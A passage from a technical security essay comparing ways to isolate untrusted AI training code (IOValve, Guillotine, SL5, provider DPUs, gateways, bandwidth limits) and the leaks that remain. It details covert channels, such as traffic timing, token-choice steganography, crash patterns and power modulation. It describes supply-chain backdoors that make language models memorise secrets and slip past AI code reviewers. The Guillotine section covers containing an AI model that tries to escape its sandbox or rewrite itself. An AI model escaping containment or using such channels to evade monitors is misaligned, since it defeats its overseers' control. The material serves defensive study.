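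Constant shaping also slows the traffic between the servers. When a model is split across two servers, they exchange intermediate results many times for every token. For Llama 3 8B, each result is 8 KiB per token, so a 256 KiB unit that carries one token for one user is 97% padding. The inference test partly avoided this problem by processing up to 50 prompts together. It also switched off the key-value cache, which a chat service would normally use to store earlier results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for every new token. Without the cache, the GPUs do more computing and exchange larger messages, both of which reduce IOValve's relative overhead.

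Batch work is a better fit. If our company wanted the finished model to summarise a month of insurance claims, it could load them all at once, run the servers overnight and collect the summaries at a time set in advance.

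## Other places to put the separate hardware

IOValve uses separate hardware to guard one server. Other designs guard something smaller, such as a few processor cores or a single GPU, or larger, such as a rack or a whole data centre. The designs differ in how much the monitor can observe, who controls it, and how much hardware it still shares with the untrusted code.

### Separate cores in one machine

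*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a server with two kinds of processor core. The design is meant to contain a powerful AI model that tries to escape from its sandbox, but the hardware could also confine a poisoned package. Model cores run only the model's code, while hypervisor cores run only the monitor and have their own caches and memory. No bus connects the model cores to the monitor's memory, so no instruction on a model core can read it. Core gapping also put the two sides on different cores, but they still shared the last-level cache and the memory controller.

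In the other direction, a hypervisor core has almost unlimited access to a model core. It can pause the model core, change its registers, run it one instruction at a time, erase everything left in its caches or cut its power. While the model core is paused, the hypervisor core can read and write its memory over a private bus. The hypervisor core can also stop the model from creating new executable code, a restriction Mickens and colleagues include to keep a model from rewriting itself.

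To use a device, the model has to ask the monitor:

1. The model core writes a request into a small area of memory that both sides can reach.
2. It sends an interrupt to a hypervisor core. The hardware limits how often it can do this, so that it cannot swamp the monitor.
3. The hypervisor core examines the request and, if the request is reasonable, operates the device itself.
4. It puts the result in the shared area and interrupts the model core.

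The same procedure applies to GPUs, so the model never controls one directly, as a virtual machine with its own GPU does.

The monitor inspects every request and can read the model's memory, so very little runs unobserved. It sends its observations to a separate detector that looks for misbehaviour. Seven administrators control the system, and five must agree to relax the restrictions but only three to tighten them. At the strictest levels, the system damages its own network and power cables or destroys the machine by fire or flooding.

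Guillotine is a workshop proposal with no prototype. It needs new processors with separate buses, attestation and protection against tampering. Some parts would be simpler than in today's chips. For example, a model core would not need the extra page tables that keep virtual machines out of the hypervisor's memory, because it has no physical path to that memory. The effect on speed is unknown and could be large, since a training job can start thousands of small pieces of work on a GPU every second and a hypervisor core would have to handle each one.

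Our company could not use Guillotine as it stands. It is designed for finished models that answer requests. Its hypervisors refuse connections from each other so that models cannot improve one another, which would also prevent two Guillotine servers from exchanging gradients. The ban on new executable code could also break training tools that compile code during a job.

Guillotine also leaves a timing channel open. The hypervisor core sends a message after the model requests it, so untrusted code could signal to someone watching the cable by choosing when to make harmless requests. The hypervisor cores could instead send messages on a fixed schedule, which their separate memory would help them keep, but Mickens and colleagues do not propose this.

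### The GPU as its own boundary

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts one of its boundaries around the GPU or other AI accelerator. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable hacking organisations. Security staff from several frontier AI labs contributed to the draft, which aims to let labs reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

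Under the draft, the accelerator controls which parts of its memory the host can reach, and the host cannot override this even with full administrative privileges. As in GuardAIn, the host cannot access the data while it is unencrypted. The draft also requires encryption on the links between accelerators, such as NVLink, and protection against tampering wherever the chip holds unencrypted data.

Current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code checks depend on an enclave on the host's processor, and that manufacturers do not promise protection against physical attacks. Current chips also cannot stop a compromised host from combining approved operations into a harmful sequence. For example, one operation might copy model weights into a buffer, and another might export the buffer's contents.

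The draft suggests two ways to prevent this. The accelerator's firmware could check the order of operations, as it does in Ascend-CC, a research design for Huawei's chips. Or the operator could merge a workload's operations into a few larger programs and verify those. The second option doesn't need the manufacturer's help but makes the software more complicated.

New hardware features take years to deploy. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) roughly estimates that adding a security component to all the leading accelerators would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after that, so it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total for chips without the component to stop being useful for this work.

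Even a perfect SL5 accelerator would not solve our company's problem. It would protect the data from the host, but not from a malicious package whose GPU code runs inside the accelerator with the records. Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed code on the accelerators that hold protected models. AI models write and run their own experiments elsewhere, without access to the protected weights. A lab that can keep untrusted code away from its secrets should do so. Our company has to run such code on its records, and requiring signatures would do little to protect them if the person who signed the code missed the backdoor.

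### A DPU that the provider controls

Many cloud servers already have a separate computer between the customer and the network. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls its version the Nitro System. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the Nitro Cards are physically separate from the server's main board but usually share an enclosure, power supply and PCIe connections with it. They run AWS's own firmware and handle networking, storage and control of the server.

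AWS runs none of its own software on the main processor of a bare-metal server. AWS's *Passive communications design* explains that the Nitro Controller manages such a server's main board through a private link to the board's baseboard management controller and through a separate security chip. On other servers, AWS's hypervisor has no networking software and never starts communication with the rest of the system. If it did, AWS would treat this as a sign of a firmware flaw or a break-in and raise an alarm.

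*SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access to memory and devices shared between servers, explains why such cards are good places to enforce rules. Every remote request must pass through the card, and host software cannot change the card's checks. The checks can also run in fixed hardware pipelines, so a busy host does not slow them down. But a check that always takes the same time does not hide when the host sent the packet.

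NVIDIA's BlueField cards can play the same role. The name of their Zero Trust mode is a little misleading, because the mode treats the tenant's host as untrusted but leaves the provider in full control of the card. NVIDIA tells the data centre's administrator to control the card through its Arm cores or management controller. According to NVIDIA's manual for *mlxprivhost*, the tool that restricts the host, most restrictions apply immediately, but opening or closing the management link called RShim requires a power cycle. An administrator who skips the power cycle could leave that link open to the tenant.

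#### How this differs from IOValve

A provider-run DPU mainly protects the provider and its other customers from the tenant. It can block forbidden connections, encrypt traffic and control access to storage. In IOValve, the company supplies the DPU's software and keys, so the DPU also protects the company from the provider's staff.

A provider's DPU normally forwards a permitted packet when the host sends it, whereas IOValve sends fixed-size messages on a fixed schedule. NVIDIA offers software for its BlueField DPUs that handles routing, access rules, storage, threat detection and monitoring, but lists no service that fills the gaps in a tenant's traffic with dummy data.

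Monitoring can even help the listener. NVIDIA says its telemetry service collects data on network traffic and storage use and exports it to monitoring platforms. An insider who can see a monitoring dashboard could look for a signal without needing access to a network switch. The dashboard would probably be too coarse to show microsecond delays, but the malicious package could instead signal by switching between heavy and light traffic every few seconds. At one bit every five seconds, a 256-bit key would leak in about 21 minutes.

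Customers get some assurance that the provider will behave. AWS (2026) says that its service terms restrict what its operators can access, and that the security company NCC Group affirmed its claims about Nitro's security in a 2023 review. This is useful evidence about the design and the company's intentions, but it does not give customers control over the card or address the threat from someone who only watches encrypted packets.

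A provider may also be reluctant to hand over its DPU. On a bare-metal server, the tenant controls everything that runs on the main processor, so the DPU is often the provider's best protection against a hostile tenant. If our company took over the DPU, the provider would have to enforce its own rules elsewhere, such as at the switch or on a second DPU further along the cable. This seems feasible because IOValve's traffic always goes to the same few destinations, but it would change how the provider runs its network.

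#### What BlueField-4 added

BlueField-4, the newest version, has 64 Arm cores and an 800 Gb/s network connection. NVIDIA says it has six times the computing power of BlueField-3, four times the memory bandwidth and twice the network bandwidth. The bigger change for security is BlueField Astra, which lets the DPU control the ConnectX-9 cards that connect GPUs in different servers.

In the past, software on the host configured these cards. With Astra, each card has a dedicated connection to the DPU, through which the provider sets rules that the tenant cannot see or change. The cards enforce the rules themselves. NVIDIA says that this lets the DPU control all of a server's network traffic for the first time, but most of that traffic does not pass through the DPU. In NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, each server has 800 Gb/s of bandwidth through the DPU and four GPU network paths of 1.6 Tb/s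 each, so about 89% of its bandwidth bypasses the DPU.

Astra would make it much harder for a tenant to reach another customer's machines over the GPU network, but it does not stop the malicious package from delaying permitted packets.

### Switches and the edge of the data centre

A middlebox is a separate machine on the cable, often a programmable switch at the top of a rack. It needs no slot in the server, and one box can serve many servers. Lee and colleagues considered a middlebox for IOValve but rejected it because the provider usually owns such a box, and they thought it impractical to give each customer full control of one box per server.

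They were also concerned about congestion. IOValve's DPU collects data from the host when it is ready, but a middlebox has to deal with whatever packets the host sends. Untrusted code could flood the box and delay the outgoing traffic it was supposed to keep regular. A box with separate hardware for incoming and outgoing packets might avoid this, but it would have to pass the same kind of congestion tests as the DPU.

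#### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, put the boundary at the edge of the data centre. They are preparing for possible international agreements that restrict some kinds of AI work. An inspector would want to know that the operator had not run undeclared jobs and sent out the results. The operator would not want the inspector to see its data, and neither would trust a processor supplied by the other.

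Their Secure Gateway Device would intercept every link between the data centre and the outside world. It would treat an outgoing packet as follows:

1. It overwrites header fields that the sender could use to hide information, such as port numbers and initial sequence numbers, and sets padding to zero.
2. It holds packets in a buffer and releases them on a fixed schedule.
3. It computes a cryptographic hash of the contents and sends only the hash to the inspector.

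Some header fields must be unpredictable, because an attacker who can guess them could hijack a connection. For these fields, the operator and the inspector each choose a random number and commit to it before seeing the other's. The device combines the two numbers, so neither side can choose the result.

The inspector can later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to produce the original data at a secure facility. There, a trusted computer can check that the declared job produces that output, without showing the data to the inspector. If the operator has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of catching it, however much traffic there was.

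Both sides can check the device itself with optical splitters, passive glass components that copy the light in one fibre into a second. The operator can use one to confirm that only hashes reach the inspector, and the inspector can use another to confirm that the operator hasn't altered the hashes.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the approach could scale to data centres with more than 100,000 accelerators. This is plausible because the device handles only traffic that enters or leaves the building, and operators can divide that traffic among many devices. Other researchers have already cleaned packet headers at 100 Gbit/s with programmable switches. But nobody has built the complete device. The team's software simulation ran at only about 39 Mbit/s, and they say outside specialists still need to test and attack the design.

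#### What would still get through

The fixed schedule alone would leave a timing channel. Suppose the device releases packets every 10 milliseconds on a 100 Gbit/s link. With packets of about 200 bytes, each release can contain up to 625,000 of them, so the sender can convey about 19 bits by choosing how many to send. That is 1,900 bit/s, enough to leak a 256-bit key in about 0.13 seconds. The order of packets from different connections could carry much more. Cankaya and colleagues would therefore fix both the number of packets per connection and their order. The sender could then signal mainly by opening and closing connections.

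An operator could also pretend that hardware had failed partway through an answer. If answers have up to 8,000 tokens, the stopping point can convey up to 13 bits. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 genuine failures a day, so an operator who faked failures at the same rate could leak roughly 1,200 bits a day, or a key in about five hours.

The largest leak is in the answers themselves. A language model often has several reasonable choices for the next token, and malicious software can pick among them to encode a message. Rerunning the model exposes most such changes, but small differences in computer arithmetic still leave room for about 0.1 bits per token. With 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, this adds up to

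0.1 × 200,000 × 2,000 = 40 million bits per second

At 40 Mbit/s, a one-terabyte model would leak in under three days. That rate is a worst case in which every GPU is generating text and the attacker controls all of it. Software that gives exactly the same result on every run could bring the rate close to zero, and Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek has released components for this.

The gateway would give our company little protection. The gradients travel between two servers in the same building and never reach it, so an insider at an internal switch could still measure their timing. The monitor cannot observe what happens inside the data centre, where anyone who can watch the network is a possible receiver. The design makes more sense for a lab that owns the whole building and can physically control who and what is inside.

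#### A physical limit on bandwidth

Thiergart and colleagues propose a simpler control at a similar boundary. They put the systems that can read a protected model's weights in a separate network, called a Weight Enclave, and limit how fast data can leave it. Hardware enforces the limit, so the limit still works if attackers take over every computer inside the enclave without being noticed.

This is Lampson's fallback of limiting the leak instead of closing it. With a limit of 250 kbit/s, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about a year, but small secrets would not be protected. A gigabyte of records could leak in nine hours and a 256-bit key in a millisecond.

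The limit works only if the secret is much larger than the output that has to leave, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. A lab that uses its model mainly for internal research could meet this condition by processing results inside the enclave and sending out only summaries. A lab serving the public would find it much harder. The 200,000 GPUs in the previous example produce 400 million tokens a second. At about 17 bits per token, the text alone needs 6.8 Gbit/s, and at that rate the one-terabyte model could be sent out in 20 minutes.

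Our company's secret is a gigabyte of records and its legitimate output is a 140-gigabyte model, so any limit on the output rate that lets the model out in a reasonable time will let the records out too.

The limit also makes it hard to train one model across several buildings. Under the draft, each Weight Enclave must be in a single facility, and staff must carry larger transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that training systems could exchange gradients this way once a day, but they list the problem as an open question.

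Elsewhere in the SL5 network, the draft requires two encryption devices from different suppliers on every connection between buildings, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. IOValve relies on a single card from one manufacturer. Adding a second encryption device outside the server would be sensible, provided it did not disturb the schedule.

### Does the sandbox have to become a rack?

Large clusters in late 2026 differ from the two servers in the IOValve tests in three ways that matter for the boundary. Servers in these clusters have several network cards each, their GPUs exchange data directly with those cards, and NVLink connections run between servers.

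#### Several network cards

Because IOValve allows no network device except the DPU, a Vera Rubin server would be left with 800 Gb/s out of 7.2 Tb/s.

The DPU might not manage the full 800 Gb/s. IOValve writes every chunk into the DPU's memory and reads it back, in both directions, so a full-speed connection needs about 3.2 Tb/s of memory bandwidth. Four times the memory bandwidth that Chang and colleagues measured for the BlueField-3's Arm cores would be about 2.4 Tb/s. The comparison is rough, because the network hardware and the Arm cores may use memory differently, but somebody should test this before relying on the full speed.

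A better solution would be for the GPU network cards to follow the schedule themselves. Each card would need enough memory to hold a few complete messages, so that it never began sending one that was still arriving from the GPU. If no message was ready, it would send a dummy. Astra already gives the DPU a protected way to configure the cards, so the DPU could set the schedule. Petrie and Aarne think modifying the network card is a promising way to put a trusted checkpoint next to an accelerator, partly because companies other than the GPU's manufacturer may be able to do it. The checkpoint they describe would check what a developer is computing. Nobody has yet built a card of this kind that also closes timing channels.

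#### GPUs that send directly

The IOValve tests did not use GPUDirect RDMA because of a limitation of the test machines. On suitable hardware, the DPU could in principle copy chunks from GPU memory into its own memory and then send them. This would shorten the data's route without changing the boundary.

Some newer communication libraries let the GPU start a network transfer without involving the host's processor. These would not work with IOValve, which hides the network hardware from everything on the host. Their developers would have to write a version that leaves messages in a buffer for the DPU to collect.

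#### NVLink between servers

NVLink is the most serious problem for a boundary drawn around one server. In a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, it connects 72 GPUs in 18 servers. WWT, a company that installs such systems, notes that this traffic does not cross a DPU. Untrusted code on one server can therefore send data to a GPU in another without the monitor detecting it.

This is harmless if both servers belong to our company and are in the same sandbox. If the second server belongs to another tenant, the software that programs the NVLink switches becomes part of our company's trusted computing base, as it does when tenants share an eight-GPU server. The two tenants' data might still pass through the same switch chips. The NVLink covert channels described earlier used direct connections, so it is unclear whether one tenant could detect another's traffic through a switch.

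The sandbox therefore has to be a whole rack if the job uses NVLink between servers, or if the company does not want to trust the separation inside the NVLink switches. On ordinary eight-GPU servers, NVLink stays inside the machine, so one server can still be the sandbox.

#### What a whole rack costs

A larger sandbox makes some things easier, because traffic inside it needs no padding or schedule and a rack can hold a large job. Even if each of the 72 GPUs had only the 80 gigabytes of memory of an H100, the rack would have 5.8 terabytes, well above the 3.25 terabytes needed to fine-tune the 405-billion-parameter Llama model.

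Our company's smaller model would fit easily in the rack, so its gradients would never leave it. Only the records would have to enter the rack and only the finished model would have to leave. The DPUs could store both and transfer them at times set in advance, which would avoid most of the overhead of constant-rate traffic.

If the company needed two racks, each would have 18 DPUs with a combined bandwidth of 14.4 Tb/s. If the DPUs ran at full speed and shared the work evenly, the racks could exchange the 140-gigabyte gradient in about 0.08 seconds, compared with 11.2 seconds over the single cable in the IOValve tests. The company could therefore manage without the GPU network cards, though a frontier lab that trains on hundreds of racks would need them much more.

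The main drawback is unused hardware. If memory needs grow in proportion to model size, fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 560 gigabytes, or seven H100s. The company would be renting a rack of 72 GPUs, roughly ten times as many as it needs, and the provider could not let anyone else use the rest. The company could spread the job over the whole rack and finish sooner, but a small job does not always divide well among that many GPUs.

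Idle time also costs more, because the company has to set when the session ends in advance. If it books the rack for 48 hours and training takes 30, it wastes 1,296 GPU-hours.

A large lab can avoid much of this waste by filling the rack with its own jobs. Signals between them would stay inside the lab's sandbox, although a malicious package in one job might reach another job's data. Small customers can't fill a rack and would do better with ordinary eight-GPU servers.

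### Comparing the boundaries

For a customer who rents servers and trusts neither the training code nor the provider's staff, the best of these options is a DPU under the customer's control. The isolation boundary goes around one server if NVLink stays inside it, and around a rack if NVLink connects multiple servers. A lab with its own building can also combine DPUs with a gateway and a bandwidth limit.

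| Boundary | Channels removed | Trust required | Performance | Hardware changes | Flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cores (Guillotine) | Caches and memory shared with the monitor; timing of requests remains | New chips, the monitor and most of the administrators | Not measured; the monitor handles every GPU request | New processors and buses | Finished models only; no connections between Guillotine servers |
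| The accelerator (SL5 draft) | Host access to data on the chip; signals from code on the chip remain | Chip manufacturer and whoever approves the code | Under 1% slower in GuardAIn's tests of a similar design | New chip features, probably years away | Approved code only |
| Provider's DPU | Forbidden connections; size and timing of permitted traffic remain | The provider, its staff and the DPU | Close to normal | None where providers already use DPUs | Almost any workload |
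| Customer's DPU around one server (IOValve) | Also size and timing of traffic, as far as the tests show | The DPU, the provider's hardware and physical security | 2–5% more training time on two servers with old GPUs | No new chips, but no other network cards | Large batch jobs on whole servers |
| Customer's DPUs around a rack | The same, and NVLink between servers stays inside | The same, for every server in the rack | Full NVLink speed inside; at most a ninth of the network bandwidth outside | The same | Whole racks only; wasteful for small jobs |
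| Secure Gateway Device | Header fields and most timing at the building's edge; model outputs remain | For a tenant, everybody with access to the internal network | Not measured; a delay of about 10 milliseconds or more | A new gateway; servers stay the same | Almost any workload inside the building |
| Physical bandwidth limit | None, but it limits the total leak | The limiter and physical security | Normal inside; large transfers out are slow | A limiter on each outgoing link | Only when the secret is much larger than the output |

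## What still leaks, and what must be trusted

Suppose the company rents whole servers with its own DPU on each, and an observer on the network learns nothing from the traffic. The records can still leave inside the finished model, because the company will eventually take it out of the sandbox and use it. The malicious package can also influence things that the DPU doesn't control, such as when the job crashes and how much power the server draws. A flaw in the DPU could also break the isolation entirely.

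### Records hidden in the model

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) were the first to demonstrate this kind of leak, in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*. Their attacker supplies the training code but cannot watch it run or receive signals from it during training. The attacker sees only the finished model. A perfect IOValve would create much the same conditions.

In the simplest attack, the code hides data in the least significant bits of the model's parameters, because those bits hardly affect its answers. For most datasets, the code could overwrite nearly 20 of each parameter's 32 bits without reducing accuracy. A model that sorted newsgroup posts by topic held 57 megabits of compressed text this way, covering 70% of its 10,000 training documents, and was as accurate as before.

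The attacker needs a copy of the model file to read those bits. Song and colleagues also tested an attacker who can only send the model inputs and read its answers. They used a model that classified faces as male or female, so each answer revealed one bit. The attacker reconstructed 17 recognisable training photos from about 170,000 answers. The model's accuracy fell by only half a percentage point.

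Our company's model has 70 billion parameters, so hiding one bit in every eighth parameter would be enough to store the full gigabyte of records. The DPU could replace the lowest bits with random ones before releasing the model, which would destroy a message hidden there. But Song and colleagues had two other methods that build the message into the parameters during training, and randomising the lowest bits would not remove it. One of these methods uses only whether each parameter is positive or negative.

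### How much a model can memorise

Training leaks some data even when the workload isn't malicious. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes models that memorise rare details of their training data while still getting better at their task. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, based on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. If the figure also holds at 70 billion parameters, our company's model could memorise about 32 gigabytes, far more than the records contain.

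The company could release something smaller, such as a LoRA adapter, which is a set of added parameters that works with an unchanged base model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found that adapters store 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. An adapter with 10 million parameters could therefore memorise 2.5 to 4.3 megabytes. That is less than half a percent of the records, but still more than a thousand two-kilobyte claim files.

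These figures measure how much a model can learn to reproduce. They do not limit what code can write directly into the adapter's file for its recipient. At 16 bits per parameter, the file has room for 20 megabytes.

The training method also affects what an honest model retains. Tan and colleagues compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for good answers among those it generates. At the same accuracy on an arithmetic task, supervised fine-tuning stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples. It also stored 92% of the information in two-digit secrets planted in the data. GRPO stored none, because the model rarely or never produced a secret by itself and so got no reward for it. Using GRPO would not protect against a malicious package, which could add its own supervised training.

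### Attacks on language models

Later attacks need less control over the training or are harder to notice. *Robust Membership Encoding* (2019) describes deliberately training a model to reveal which records it was trained on. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), the attacker controls only part of the training data and makes the model leak a different record that the attacker has never seen. With language models, this attack extracted the record in up to 100% of cases.

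*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to our company's situation. The victim downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on a machine with no network connection. The victim's own scripts and training framework are clean, but the code that came with the model is malicious. It looks for passwords, keys and similar secrets in the training data and makes the model memorise them. Once the victim puts the model online, the attacker recovers the secrets by asking it questions.

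In tests with planted secrets, the attacker recovered exact copies of more than 98% of them, and the model's scores on its real task fell by 1–3%. Four code-scanning tools raised no alerts. In 30 reviews, two AI models described the code as unusual engineering but did not flag an attack. Training took 13.8% longer, which a careful user might notice. The attack was also less reliable when the data contained more secrets. With nearly twice as many, the attacker recovered 67% of them from a model with three billion parameters and 85% from one with eight billion.

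Many users run such code. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, require users to run code supplied by the model's publisher. They recommend refusing such code by default and removing keys and passwords from the data before training. Removing keys and passwords would help our company whatever other measures it takes, but the claims themselves would remain in the data.

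Differential privacy, which NetShaper applied to network traffic, can also limit how much a trained model reveals about any one record. It reduced the attack's success to zero, but the model lost more than half of its improvement from fine-tuning. The malicious code could also have switched the protection off, because both ran in the same process. Differential privacy also stopped the main attack in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, but a second attack in the same paper got around it.

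### DLBox: allowing only ordinary training

In *DLBOX* (NDSS security conference, 2025), Hur, Kim and colleagues tried to restrict how the code may train a model. In their example, a hospital lets a start-up train a model on its scans. The start-up writes the training code and receives the model, so it is both the sender and the receiver of any hidden message.

Hur and colleagues accept that no system can prevent every leak here, because a useful model has to retain something about its data. Instead, they try to rule out everything except ordinary training, in which a model learns common patterns and no record gets special treatment. DLBox has three rules:

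- **Preparation:** every record goes through the same processing, such as resizing or cropping.
- **Gradients:** every gradient comes from a loss, a measure of the model's error, that the code calculates in the same way for each record.
- **Updates:** only these gradients may change the model, and every record must contribute.

A program that copied one scan into the parameters would break the last two rules. DLBox enforces the rules as follows:

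1. The hospital's data goes into a confidential virtual machine, together with libraries that the hospital trusts, such as PyTorch. The start-up's code runs in a separate process.
2. The start-up's code receives only references to the data. To process a scan, it asks the protected side to run a library function, and gets back a reference to the result.
3. DLBox records every operation on each scan and summarises the history as a hash.
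4. Before training, it checks that all the histories match and that every scan appears exactly once.
5. It analyses the code that calculates the loss and rejects it if the code uses anything except the scan it is given.
6. DLBox trains the model and releases it only if all the checks succeed.

To measure the benefit, the researchers counted how many training images an attacker could recover from one released model. An image counted if a different model classified it correctly and its pixels were roughly similar to the original's. They compared DLBox with simpler checks, each stricter than the one before:

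| Check before release | Small photos (60,000) | Faces (20,000) | Chest X-rays (15,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| File must be a model | 17,060 | 5,685 | 1,853 |
| Model must also be accurate | 2,470 | 113 | 53 |
| Code must also not memorise deliberately | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1 |
| DLBox | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

A model could be accurate and still contain thousands of photos, so testing its accuracy is not enough to rule out a leak. DLBox increased training time by an average of 4% for image models, with a maximum of 38% for one very small model, and by about 2% for language models.

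In the last row, Hur and colleagues entered zero for most of the attacks because the rules forbid them. The zero for model inversion, which tries to reconstruct data from an honestly trained model, comes from 100 attempts that recovered no images. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker with similar data of their own might partially recover some.

The DLBox paper also describes a way around the rules. An attacker who already knows part of a record can write a filter that blanks out every record without that feature, so the model learns from only one record even though the code treats them all identically. DLBox was not tested against an attack like the one by Li and colleagues, whose code could run the same search for keys on every record. The ban on outside data in the loss calculation might stop that attack, because it has to keep the secrets it finds and train on them again.

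DLBox is less useful when the libraries it depends on are suspect. It trusts PyTorch and relies on PyTorch Lightning for some of its checks, and attackers poisoned PyTorch Lightning in April 2026. Our company would have to examine one version of each library and use only that version. DLBox also doesn't cover hardware side channels. It rejects some common training techniques, such as sampling rare records more often, unless the data owner loosens the rules.

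#### Who gets the model

The company can also control who receives the model. If only its own staff use it, and it runs in a sandbox like the one that trained it, the hidden records do not reach the attacker. If the company offers the model as a public chatbot, the author of the malicious package can question it. A two-kilobyte claim file is roughly 500 tokens, so a single answer could contain all of it. Publishing the parameters would be worse, since the attacker could search them at leisure. The company should therefore keep the model as confidential as the records, even if it performs perfectly in tests.

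### Crashes, restarts and the end of a job

Untrusted code can crash the host at any time. The DPU can keep sending dummy data after a crash, but outsiders may still find out. The provider may log the server's restart, or the company may report a fault or book more time.

An event that can happen at any of N distinguishable times conveys at most log₂ N bits. If there are k crashes, the number of possible patterns is the number of ways to choose k times out of N, so the limit is

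log₂ (N! / (k!(N − k)!))

A 48-hour booking has 172,800 seconds. The table shows the most information a malicious package could convey, assuming that no crashes are accidental and that the observer knows how many to expect when counting them.

| What outsiders can see | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| One crash, to the nearest second | 17 bits |
| Ten crashes, to the nearest second | 152 bits |
| 18 crashes, to the nearest second | 261 bits |
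| Whether there was any crash in each hour | 48 bits |
| Only whether the job needed a second booking | 1 bit |

Eighteen crashes could leak a 256-bit key. The company can greatly reduce the leak by investigating after two or three crashes instead of restarting the job every time. It also has to add up the bits leaked across jobs, because a package that leaks 17 bits per job could leak the key in 16 jobs.

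IOValve's DPU can restart the host and reinstall its software by itself, so the company could let it handle crashes and hold all error messages until the booked end of the session. But if the job fails permanently in the first hour of a 48-hour session, the servers sit idle for the other 47.

Reporting at fixed times is a reasonable compromise. Suppose the DPU reports only "running" or "failed" every 12 hours, and the company gives up on the job after the first failure. Four reports then have only five possible outcomes, which can convey at most 2.3 bits. The servers never sit idle for more than 12 hours before the company learns of the failure.

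Error reports need more care than the timing of the crash because they can contain a copy of the program's memory, including the records, and developers often ask users for these reports. The company should read them only on its own machines.

### Power, radio, sound and heat

A server also has physical effects on its surroundings, which could leak data. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys the physical paths that data could take out of a cluster. MIRI's technical governance team studies how countries could check that others keep to agreements on AI.

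The table separates the survey's results by whether the channel needs special hardware. This distinction matters for our company because a malicious package can change what the server's ordinary parts do, but it cannot install a transmitter.

| Path | Software on ordinary hardware | Special or hidden hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | 300 kbit/s close up, 100 kbit/s through 15 cm of concrete | No figure given |
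| Power lines | 1 kbit/s | Several Mbit/s |
| Magnetic fields | 40 bit/s through a metal cage | 100 bit/s through 1 mm of aluminium |
| Sound in air | No figure given | 800 kbit/s at 0.7 m, 180 kbit/s at 6 m |
| Sound in metal | No figure given | 17 Mbit/s through 6 cm of steel |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | No figure given | Hundreds of kbit/s (estimate) |

The survey gives no leakage rate for heat, which it describes as too slow to need a defence. This makes sense under the survey's tolerance of a few kilobits per second, but a slow channel could still leak a key.

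BitJabber, the study behind the fast radio result, used software to make a computer's memory chips emit a signal. The range was about 3 metres with a metal PC case and more than 8 metres with a glass one. The tests used desktops with an older type of memory, and a hall full of servers would probably add noise. The receiver needs an antenna nearby, so the threat comes mainly from people inside the building, whom IOValve's threat model excludes.

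Leaks through power use are harder to block because the receiver may not need to be on site. Many data centres have power meters that staff can read over the network. If a hacker could read our server's consumption once a second, the malicious package could leak a key within minutes by switching the GPUs between heavy and light work. Lee and colleagues' threat model includes side channels that need no physical access, but a DPU cannot hide how much power the host uses. The provider could restrict access to the meters or report only averages over long periods.

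#### The Shannon–Hartley bound

The rates in the table show what researchers achieved, so a better design might be faster. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives an upper limit instead:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. The formula applies when this ratio is the same across the band.

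Commercial power filters block high frequencies but let through those up to several kilohertz, so data can still leak through power cables. With a 10-kilohertz band, one cable can carry at most 10 kbit/s if the signal is as strong as the noise, or 67 kbit/s if it is 100 times as strong. A group of eight racks has 64 such cables, which together could carry 640 kbit/s to 4.3 Mbit/s.

The defender can weaken the signal with metal walls and filters, and raise the noise with a jammer. To limit a radio band one gigahertz wide to 1 kbit/s, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as strong as the signal. MIRI considers this feasible. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, although AI racks are harder to shield this well because they need openings for air, power and cables.

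Jamming could also hide the attacker's signal from the defender's own sensors. The survey suggests giving the sensors a copy of the jamming signal so they can subtract it, or switching the jammer off briefly at unpredictable moments. The attacker must then use a signal too weak for the sensors to detect.

The bound applies to any code the attacker might invent, but S is the strongest signal the attacker can send without being caught. The defender has to estimate this from the sensors and from inspections. If inspectors take apart n randomly chosen racks, and a share p of all racks contains a hidden device, the chance of finding at least one is

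1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Taking apart ten racks would put about $40 million of hardware at risk. It would have a 65% chance of catching an owner who had modified one rack in ten, but less than a 10% chance if the owner had modified one in a hundred. These odds assume that inspectors recognise every device they find, which the survey describes as uncertain.

#### What the defences cost

MIRI estimates that defending eight racks worth $32 million would take $35,000 to $150,000 of parts, or about 0.1–0.5% of the racks' value, including metal enclosures, jammers, sensors and power filters. The estimate leaves out guards and the hardware lost in inspections. It comes from a three-week project, and nobody has yet built and attacked a prototype, so the claim that defence would cost less than 1% of the cluster's value is tentative.

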